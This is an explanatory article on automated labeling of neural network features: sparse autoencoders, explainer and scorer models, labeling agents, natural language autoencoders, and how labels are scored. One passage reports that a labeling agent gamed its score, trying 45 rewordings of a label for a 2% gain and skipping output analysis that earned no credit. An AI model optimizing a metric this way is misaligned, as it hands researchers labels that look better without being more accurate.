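# Automated feature labeling and which neural network features count as unexplained

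## Features, labels and the meanings of "unexplained"

Automated feature labeling is a method in interpretability research, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks. Researchers split a language model's internal activity into many units called features. A second language model, the explainer, reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description, called a label, of what they have in common. Another model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature is active, and the success rate of those predictions is the label's score. Researchers often call a feature unexplained when it gets no label or a low-scoring one, but they also use the word for several other situations, some of which this process cannot detect.

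### From text to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts the tokens to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces the next token (Mint, *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*). Most of the neurons that researchers study are in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one unit in the middle of an MLP, whose output for a given token is a single number called its activation. The list of activations at one point in the network is called an activation vector.

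Neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret the network one neuron at a time. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

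The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons, so any one neuron takes part in many combinations. This works if the concepts are sparse, meaning only a few are present at any moment, because the network can then usually identify which combination produced a given vector.

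Bricken and colleagues also showed that a neuron that responds to a mix of situations can lower a model's loss (the penalty for poor prediction) even without superposition. Their toy model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favor the mixed neuron.

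Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write its two halves as follows. The encoder turns an activation vector into feature activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns the feature activations back into an approximation of the vector:

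$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector for one token, $f$ is a much longer list with one number for each feature in the dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of $x$. The weight matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation, plus $b_{\text{dec}}$.

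Training adjusts the SAE so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ and most of $f$ is zero. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes two ways to enforce this sparsity. Some SAEs add a penalty that grows with the feature activations, and others keep only the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. The SAE that Kim and colleagues examined turns vectors of 3,584 numbers into lists of 16,384 feature activations. Typically, fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on a given input.

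Researchers hope that each entry in the dictionary will stand for one concept, but the training objective contains no term for concepts. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An entry that makes no sense could therefore reflect something odd in the model or be a by-product of the dictionary.

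### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

In 2026 several researchers questioned whether neurons need this treatment. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

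Part of the argument is that people gave up too early on finding what a neuron's inputs have in common. A line that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything* describes polysemanticity as "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. This is decent evidence for the new reading, since neither result would be expected of a neuron that detects cats and cars. A neuron in a frontier language model seemed to respond to a mix of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

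Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. The disagreement is partly about words. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, grant that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

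Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron may fire on unrelated inputs, but they found it contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So a neuron whose inputs seem incoherent can still have fairly coherent effects. Most labels describe only the inputs, so they can miss this coherence.

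### Labeling by machine

There are too many neurons or dictionary entries for people to read them all. Kim and colleagues say a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and the largest dictionaries have millions. The three experts who tried their inspection tool took between half a minute and a little over a minute per judgment. At a minute each, one person would need about seven working weeks to judge 16,384 features and about eight years to judge a million. Studies that rely on manual inspection usually examine a sample of around a hundred.

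In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the job by having GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Others then applied the method to SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline for doing this and illustrates the three steps with a real feature.

The pipeline first runs the model over a large body of text and records where each feature is active. For this feature, the activating examples include the fragments "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility".

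Next, the explainer reads such examples and writes a label. Here it wrote that the feature marks prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a "return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context".

In the last step, the scorer receives the label and some new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. In the illustration, it picks out "We needed to go back-to", a mention of the term "regression" and "game species were driven", and rejects a passage about a baritone and one about students entering school. The pipeline compares these answers with the recorded activations to produce a score.

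The explainer's label is reasonable but broader than the evidence for it. It covers any change of position or state, while "going back" would be enough to cover every activating example in the illustration. A scorer using the label could therefore accept much text that has nothing to do with returning. Whether this lowers the label's score depends on which passages the scorer has to sort.

### What "unexplained" can mean

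Bricken and colleagues set out three conditions for a useful dictionary: it should be possible to describe when each feature is active, it should be possible to describe what the feature does to later layers in a way that fits the first description, and the features together should account for a significant part of what the layer does. The standard labeling process checks only the first condition, so it counts a feature as unexplained if the feature fired too rarely to get a label or got a label that scored below some cut-off.

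Some features fire so rarely that the explainer has few or no examples to work from. A few of these are dead, meaning they stopped responding to any input during the SAE's training. Others respond to material that the chosen text doesn't contain. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large dictionary never fired on their main text sample, compared with 1% on a sample closer to the SAE's training data. Since the dictionary was the same, the choice of text explains most of the features that never fired on the main sample.

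A low score is harder to interpret. Paulo and colleagues expect one when a feature has no simple interpretation, and in that case the process has worked as intended. But they also describe a feature that scores 0.6 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, even though its function is fairly clear. When active, it makes the model write words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple pattern, so a label based on them does badly. They call this an output feature.

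The explainer can also fail by missing a pattern in the examples, such as a recurring word fragment or a shared topic. Or the scorer may misapply a good label. Paulo and colleagues found that, for the same features, larger explainers produced higher-scoring labels and smaller scorers gave lower scores. Kim and colleagues make the general complaint that users cannot tell from a low score whether the SAE or the explainer failed.

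Features with no coherent pattern are therefore a narrower category than features with low-scoring labels. Kim and colleagues use the category "noisy activation" only for features whose activating examples have nothing discernible in common. Someone has to judge this by looking at the examples, and their three experts disagreed mainly over how strictly to separate well-explained features from noisy ones. A unit might also, as OpenAI suggested, represent a single concept that humans do not understand or have no word for, in which case it would look like noise to a person examining it.

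The opposite problem is a label that scores well but omits the feature's function. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The label "periods" would predict its activity perfectly, but the neuron might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. Shone and Dunlap give a real case. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, but the automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that a unit with an innocent description could still do something else in combination with others. Pipelines that score labels only against activations would count all such units as explained.

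The remaining sense of "unexplained" applies to the dictionary as a whole. An SAE never rebuilds its input exactly, and the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction error. Researchers report how well an SAE reconstructs its input as the "fraction of variance explained", one of the measures used in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). "Explained" here is a statistical term for how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces. An SAE could score highly on this measure even if nobody had labeled or understood any of its features.

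Even perfect labels for every feature would leave out the SAE's reconstruction error, because no feature represents it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that this error is far from random. A linear function of the original activation vector predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. Some of the error may consist of features that the SAE has not yet learned, which a larger dictionary could pick up and a pipeline could try to label. The part that the linear function cannot predict contains fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it do worse.

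## How a label is written, and which features never get one

A feature can get a label only if it is active somewhere in the text researchers run through the model. Paulo and colleagues use 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public dataset for training language models, and process them in windows of 256 tokens.

### Features with too few examples

Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the sample. Paulo and colleagues counted the rarest ones in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The shares below are averages across the model's layers, each of which has its own SAE.

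| Features in dictionary | Text | Window | Fired fewer than 200 times | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | about 10% | – |

About 18,000 more features per layer fire at least once on the Pile, a public dataset closer to the SAE's training data. Longer windows also make more features fire, probably because some features respond to things that occur only well into a document. Whether a feature ever fires therefore depends on the text sample and the window length, and "never fires" means little if a study doesn't report both.

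The choice of text affects label quality much less. Detection tests whether a scorer can use a label to pick out activating passages, and guessing scores 0.5. Among features that fired, the median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile.

Larger dictionaries seem to have more of these rare features. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the 131,000-feature SAE learned more features specific to its training data than the smaller one. If so, the share of features without enough examples will tend to grow as dictionaries get larger, unless the text sample improves too.

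A sample of tokens can miss a rare feature entirely if it is too small. If a feature fires independently on a fraction $p$ of all tokens, a sample of $N$ tokens contains no example of it with probability of about $e^{-pN}$. For a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average, a sample of 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of containing no example. Real activations often cluster in a few documents, which makes a miss more likely.

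Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse features and their labels, uses a larger sample. For one dictionary of Gemma 3 27B, it lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. But this text comes from two collections of chatbot conversations, so features for material that rarely comes up in chats could still have too few examples.

### What the explainer sees

For each feature with enough examples, Paulo and colleagues' pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each passage gives their activation strengths. The explainer is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

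The explainer is prompted to find what the marked text has in common and describe it concisely. It may ignore uninformative examples but must not list several possible interpretations. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

The prompt doesn't tell the explainer that it can answer that the examples have nothing in common. An explainer that follows its instructions will therefore label even an incoherent feature, though the label will probably be vague. As a result, the features left without a label are mostly those with too few examples, and incoherent features are detected only if their labels score badly.

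If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the ban on listing alternatives forces the explainer to write one description broad enough to cover both or to leave one out.

The 32-token passages are also a limitation. Paulo and colleagues expect them to be long enough for most features, but not for those that depend on longer stretches of text. Showing longer passages would require either fewer examples or a more capable and expensive explainer, so they left these features for later work. Such a feature can have plenty of examples and still get a poor label, because the passages leave out what it responds to.

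Other settings make little difference. On a test set of more than 500 features, the median detection score was 0.71 with 10 examples, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Asking the explainer to reason step by step gave a median of 0.73. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, had found in 2024 that such reasoning made explainers focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the median only to 0.75, and labels that a person wrote for 100 features scored 0.74. Scores vary much more from feature to feature. With the standard settings, the middle half of detection scores ranges from 0.63 to 0.85.

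Labels are cheap to write this way. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million features, excluding scoring. In July 2024, EleutherAI had estimated $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a similar setup.

### Narrow labels and broad labels

A feature can be active on thousands of tokens, but the explainer is given only 40 passages. The simplest choice is to show it the passages where the feature is most strongly active. The alternative is to sample from the whole range of activation strengths, either at random or by sorting the activating passages into ten groups by strength and drawing from each.

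Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's strongest examples are concise and specific but miss much of its weaker activity. Sampling examples from the whole range of activation strengths covers more of that activity but can produce labels that are too broad.

One feature responds to the word "buffer" and similar words. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrow one. Buffy and a chemical buffer have no meaning in common, so the feature seems to respond partly to spelling, which was not apparent from the strongest examples.

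The other feature got a better label from its strongest examples, which are about food, often leftovers. That label scored 0.89. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. With a cut-off of 0.7, say, the sampling rule would determine whether this feature counts as explained.

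Across the whole test set, the two approaches score much closer together. The median detection score was 0.72 with the strongest examples and 0.74 with either way of sampling the whole range. On fuzzing, which tests whether the label helps a scorer recognize correctly marked tokens, the medians were 0.73 and 0.76 to 0.77. The scoring passages came from all ten strength groups, which favors labels written from the same mix. EleutherAI noted about its earlier experiments that matching the examples used for writing and testing should raise scores. The choice of sampling therefore changes the average only slightly, but it can determine whether an individual feature counts as explained, so it would make sense to try both before calling a feature unexplained.

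### Agents that test their own labels

In the standard pipeline, the explainer is shown its examples once and gets no feedback on whether its label is right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (a 2026 survey) treats a feature description as a hypothesis to be checked against new activating passages and passages that nearly fit it. Several groups have built agents that run these checks while writing the label.

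In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-5 the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and have it propose four candidate labels. For each candidate, the agent writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the model and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the candidate, or tries another text. The final label can combine several accepted candidates, which suits features with more than one meaning.

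Neuronpedia's existing label for one feature in the model Qwen3-4B was about negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". A single-pass explainer could have found this only if its examples happened to include passages where the feature did not activate.

Han and colleagues compared their labels with ones from the website's single-pass method, also using GPT-5, on 120 features in three models. Generative accuracy, which measures how reliably new text written from a label activates the feature, rose in all 12 layers they tested, in the best case from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the label predicts activations on text the explainer has not seen, improved less. The gain was 0.05 or smaller in eight of the 12 layers, and one layer showed none. Predictive accuracy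 is the better guide to label quality, because the agent runs a very similar test to the generative one while it works.

In a project for the research program SPAR, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. They had judged 19 of the pipeline's first 50 labels for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary to be faulty, and they gave the agent tools to address those faults. It could look at weaker activations, write examples meant to disprove its own hypothesis, compare pairs of texts that differ in one element, and increase the feature's activation while the model generated text. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the machine labels.

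Across three tests on 27 features, the pipeline's labels averaged 83.8% and the agent's averaged 81.6%. Each had the best label on 13 features. Labels by human experts, who could also test prompts and turn features up or down, averaged 67.6% and were best on one feature. On detection alone, the experts' labels scored 58.0%, the agent's 80.9% and the pipeline's 85.1%.

Human labels scored low in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study but did as well as machine labels in the study by Paulo and colleagues. This is probably because Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts wrote a different kind of label. They were meant to cover edge cases, set clear limits and mention effects on the output, and the scorer applied these labels poorly. For example, the pipeline labeled one feature as the phrase "so far", while the human label also covered "thus far" and "to date". The human label scored 59% on detection, and the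 pipeline's scored 97.5%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline identifies what features represent better than experts do.

The agent, meanwhile, learned to optimize for the score. In one run it tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain 2%, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used the tool for studying output effects, because describing them earned no credit in the tests. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result outperformed both the agent and the pipeline.

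A more recent agent reports better results on a different test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, present DAFI, which describes both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes in the model's output. Its score for the first part combines two numbers:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Act} \cdot \mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act} + \mathrm{Bnd}}$$

Act is the share of prompts fitting the label that activate the feature. Bnd is the share of prompts just outside the label that leave the feature inactive. A label that is too broad lowers Act, because some prompts that fit it don't activate the feature, and a label that is too narrow lowers Bnd.

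On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. Part of this lead may come from DAFI getting this score as feedback for up to ten rounds. One of its listed remedies for a low Act score is to narrow the label and write new test prompts. A result on fixed passages that the agent never saw would be more convincing.

DAFI can also find activating tokens when examples are scarce. It can put every token in the model's vocabulary into a very short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and test which ones activate the feature. This requires processing about 0.59 million token positions per feature, compared with 4.72 million for a scan of the corpus. Labels that started from this evidence reached 88.5% after refinement, close to the 91.4% for labels that started from corpus examples. In one case Liu and colleagues describe, the method found activating tokens that were missing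 from the available corpus examples.

Researchers could use the same method on features that never fired on their text sample. It would work best for features that a single word can trigger, and would miss many that need a longer context. All 100 features in the experiment had corpus examples, so the experiment does not show how often the method would succeed on features without them.

Agents are far too expensive for labeling every feature in a dictionary. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that rate, a million features would cost at least $390,000, about 2,000 times as much as the standard labels. DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per feature. For now, agents make most sense for re-examining features that matter to a particular investigation.

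### Labels from a feature's direction

All the methods described so far need text that activates the feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction in the SAE's decoder, without using such text.

The model reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". At one chosen layer, the method adds the feature's direction to the activation vectors of the last four tokens:

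$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the vectors at those positions. The constant $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets how strongly the direction is added. The model then completes the sentence with a label of at most 15 tokens. Training adjusts only the parts of the model after the chosen layer to make the completions match existing labels from Neuronpedia. The largest training set had 48,000 features.

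Another language model scores the result by judging whether the new label agrees with the existing one for features outside the training set. With the best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, the labels agreed for 52.3% of features that met the standard for training data and 56.1% of features that met a stricter one. Agreement reached 80.5% for features near the start of the dictionary, which the SAE's training prioritizes. Without the extra training, agreement for the same model was 1% to 3%, so most of the ability comes from the extra training. Smaller models did worse, especially in late layers, with agreement between 4% and 11% for the deepest layer tested in the 1B model.

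Agreement is a loose standard. The judge accepts a label that is broader or narrower than the reference label, or directly associated with it. The reference label comes from activating examples and may be wrong. In some disagreements, the new method's label is better. For example, one feature's strongest activation is always on the word "forever". The existing label describes "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's label is just "forever".

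The bigger limitation is that the 52.3% applies only to features that the older method had already explained reasonably well. Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one Gemma 3 27B dictionary by hand. In 155, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate existing label. They therefore filtered the training and test data to keep only features with consistent examples and a matching label.

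SAEVerbalizer produces a label for any direction, including the direction of a feature that never fires or whose examples make no sense. Using it on a whole dictionary would leave no feature unlabeled, but the tests so far give no reason to trust its labels for these two kinds of features.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go a step further and describe a model's activations without a dictionary of features. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activation vector for one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt vector close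 to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation vector, $z$ is the verbalizer's description, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the vector the reconstructor produces from that description. The formula doesn't require $z$ to be readable or true. To get sensible text, the researchers first train the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text before each token, then penalize it for drifting too far from its starting point.

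One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written the second line, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

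The finished NLAs reproduce 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% before the main stage of training. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the percentage only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

But NLA descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA might correctly name the dynasty and then mention a source that is not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims were also more reliable when they recurred across neighboring tokens.

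The English descriptions that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces are not feature labels. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a sparse autoencoder's features are labeled after training, whereas an NLA uses the description in place of a dictionary. An NLA therefore has no list of features that could go unlabeled. Anything it fails to capture shows up as variance that the reconstructor cannot recover, unless a plausible guess from the verbalizer hides the gap.

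Researchers can still derive feature labels from an NLA in two ways. They can give the verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation vector. This takes little compute, but the resulting label is speculative because the verbalizer was trained on whole activations, not single directions. They can also run the NLA on the feature's activating examples and have an explainer summarize the descriptions.

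An informal test of the second approach used 40 features from a Gemma 3 27B dictionary. The labels scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, and so did labels written directly from each feature's five strongest examples. Because both kinds did badly, the result is weak evidence about NLAs. The low scores may be due to the narrow choice of examples or to the dictionary, which belongs to the same family as the one where Meng and colleagues found no coherent pattern in most features.

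## How a label is scored

Depending on the scoring method, the scorer uses a label to predict the feature's activation on every token, whether a passage activates the feature at all, whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature, or how the model's output changes when researchers increase the feature's activation. A label can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a study's choice of test affects which features it counts as unexplained.

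### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation for OpenAI's study of GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the recorded activations, calculated over all tokens of all test passages together:

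$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the recorded activation on token $t$ of passage $s$, $\hat{a}_{st}$ is the prediction, and bars mark averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the recorded activations score about 0.

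Suppose a passage has four tokens and the feature is active only on the third, with activations 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 score 1, because correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 5, 5 and 0 score 0.58, because they predict equal activation on the third token and the one before it.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the score into two parts:

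$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}\;r_w + \sqrt{B\hat{B}}\;r_b$$

The first part depends on $r_w$, which measures how well the scorer predicts differences between tokens within a passage, and the second depends on $r_b$, which measures how well it predicts differences between the average activations of passages. $B$ is the share of the variation in the recorded activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. A scorer can therefore raise its simulation score by predicting which passages activate the feature, even if it is poor at predicting which tokens in them do.

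The test passages are usually a mix of the feature's strongest activating examples and random text. Paulo and colleagues note that this mix introduces bias, but researchers use it because simulation takes a lot of compute and the mix gives a steadier score from few passages. The mix also limits what a high score means. OpenAI interprets a score of at least 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's behavior on its strongest examples, which is a weaker claim than accounting for most of its behavior overall. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had labels that scored this high. In Chen's sample of 400 neurons from the same data, the average score was 0.16.

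Papers also differ in how they calculate the score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists Bricken and colleagues among those who used Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of activations instead of their sizes. The choice of measure can change which scorer looks better. Chen gave OpenAI's labels to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, and compared its predictions with GPT-4's. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on Pearson correlation (0.197 vs. 0.160) but lower on Spearman correlation (0.074 vs. 0.083).

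The main weakness of simulation is that it rarely penalizes a label for being too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" would predict activity on every "stop", but the label could still get a high score because random passages seldom contain the word.

Simulation also doesn't measure a neuron's effect on the rest of the model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the neurons OpenAI had labeled activate on all and only the text that fits their labels, and whether they play a causal role in how the model handles the labeled concept. They found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence, and little or no evidence that the neurons play that causal role.

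### Detection

Paulo and colleagues think a label should first of all separate text that activates the feature from text that does not. A feature is inactive on almost all tokens, so predicting only whether it is active could capture most of the variation in its activations.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled passages with nothing marked in them. It answers 1 for each passage it expects to activate the feature and 0 for the others. The score is the balanced accuracy of these answers over all the test passages:

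$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{non-activating passages rejected}}{\text{all non-activating passages}}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones. If the scorer accepts 80 of the activating passages and 10 of the others, its success rates on the two groups are 0.80 and 0.90, and the label's balanced accuracy is their average, 0.85.

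Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the groups of activating and non-activating passages are the same size. EleutherAI's earlier tests used 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, so a scorer that accepted every passage would have had an ordinary accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

A balanced test can make a label look much more precise than it would be on ordinary text. In the example, 80 of the 90 accepted passages (89%) activate the feature. But if the feature were active in only one passage in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 passages would contain 100 that activate it and 99,900 that don't. The scorer would accept 80 of the first group and 9,990 of the second, so fewer than 1% of the accepted passages would activate the feature. A score of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that the label is related to the feature, but it does not mean that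 text fitting the label will usually activate it.

Broad labels also score too well in detection when the non-activating passages are random, for the same reason as in simulation. EleutherAI tried a stricter check, generation scoring, in which a language model writes ten texts that fit the label and the researchers test whether those texts activate the feature. A significant share of 300 labels failed to produce activating text. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

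The scorer in a detection test doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature, so a label that describes the right kind of passage can score well even if it is wrong about the token.

Some errors may come from the instructions rather than the label. In their published prompt, Paulo and colleagues tell the scorer to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although no tokens are marked in this test. The prompt's worked example uses a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a passage about tackles and guards counts as a match but one about a defensive end does not, which seems inconsistent with the label.

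### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests whether a label identifies the right tokens. The scorer reads the label and five passages with some tokens marked, and accepts a passage only if every marked token fits the label. The score is again balanced accuracy, based on how many correctly marked passages the scorer accepts and how many wrongly marked ones it rejects.

The difficulty depends on how researchers produce the wrong marks. The first version of EleutherAI's method took passages that activate the feature and marked random inactive tokens in them, so the scorer had to tell tokens apart within a passage that might fit the label overall. EleutherAI found that scorers mostly failed to reject these passages, which it considered concerning because it had picked the wrong tokens at random. The pipelines that Chen examined put the wrong marks in passages where the feature is inactive, so the scorer can often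 reject a passage because nothing in it fits. Chen also found that a rule that doesn't use the label can work out the answer from the number and position of the marks.

A label that names the right tokens but the wrong context tends to do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues studied a feature that is active on "is" in passages such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its label describes verbs that connect a subject to further information, often in a "formal or descriptive tone". When "is" was marked, the scorer identified it as a linking verb and accepted the passage, and the label scored 0.90 on fuzzing.

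Without the marks, the scorer had to decide which passages activate the feature, and linking verbs are very common. It rejected passages where the feature was active and accepted others where it was not, including one about spending money to prevent larger problems. The detection score was 0.43, worse than guessing. The label identifies the right kind of word but doesn't explain why this feature responds to some uses of "is" and not others.

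Fuzzing can also overstate how precisely a label locates activity. Another feature's label, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could pass the fuzzing test just by checking whether the marked text was a link, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the link were active.

### Embedding similarity and surprisal

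Two cheaper methods rank passages by how well they fit the label, without asking a scorer for a yes or no. Both use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big(q(x^{+}) > q(x^{-})\big)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the measure of fit, $x^{+}$ is an activating passage and $x^{-}$ is a non-activating one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

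Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that related texts get similar vectors, processes the label $z$ and each passage $x$. The fit is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$q_{\text{emb}}(x) = \cos\big(e(z), e(x)\big)$$

Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

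Embedding similarity works best when the label and the passages share a topic. One label describes logical operators and conjunctions, and its feature is active on "plus" in a sentence about "installation and construction costs". The label scored 0.73 when a language model simulated the feature, but only 0.43 on embedding similarity, because a sentence about costs does not resemble a description of conjunctions. Another label vaguely described words for direction, movement or progression. It scored 0.74 on embedding similarity because most activating passages mentioned motion, but only 0.04 in simulation, where the scorer picked the wrong tokens.

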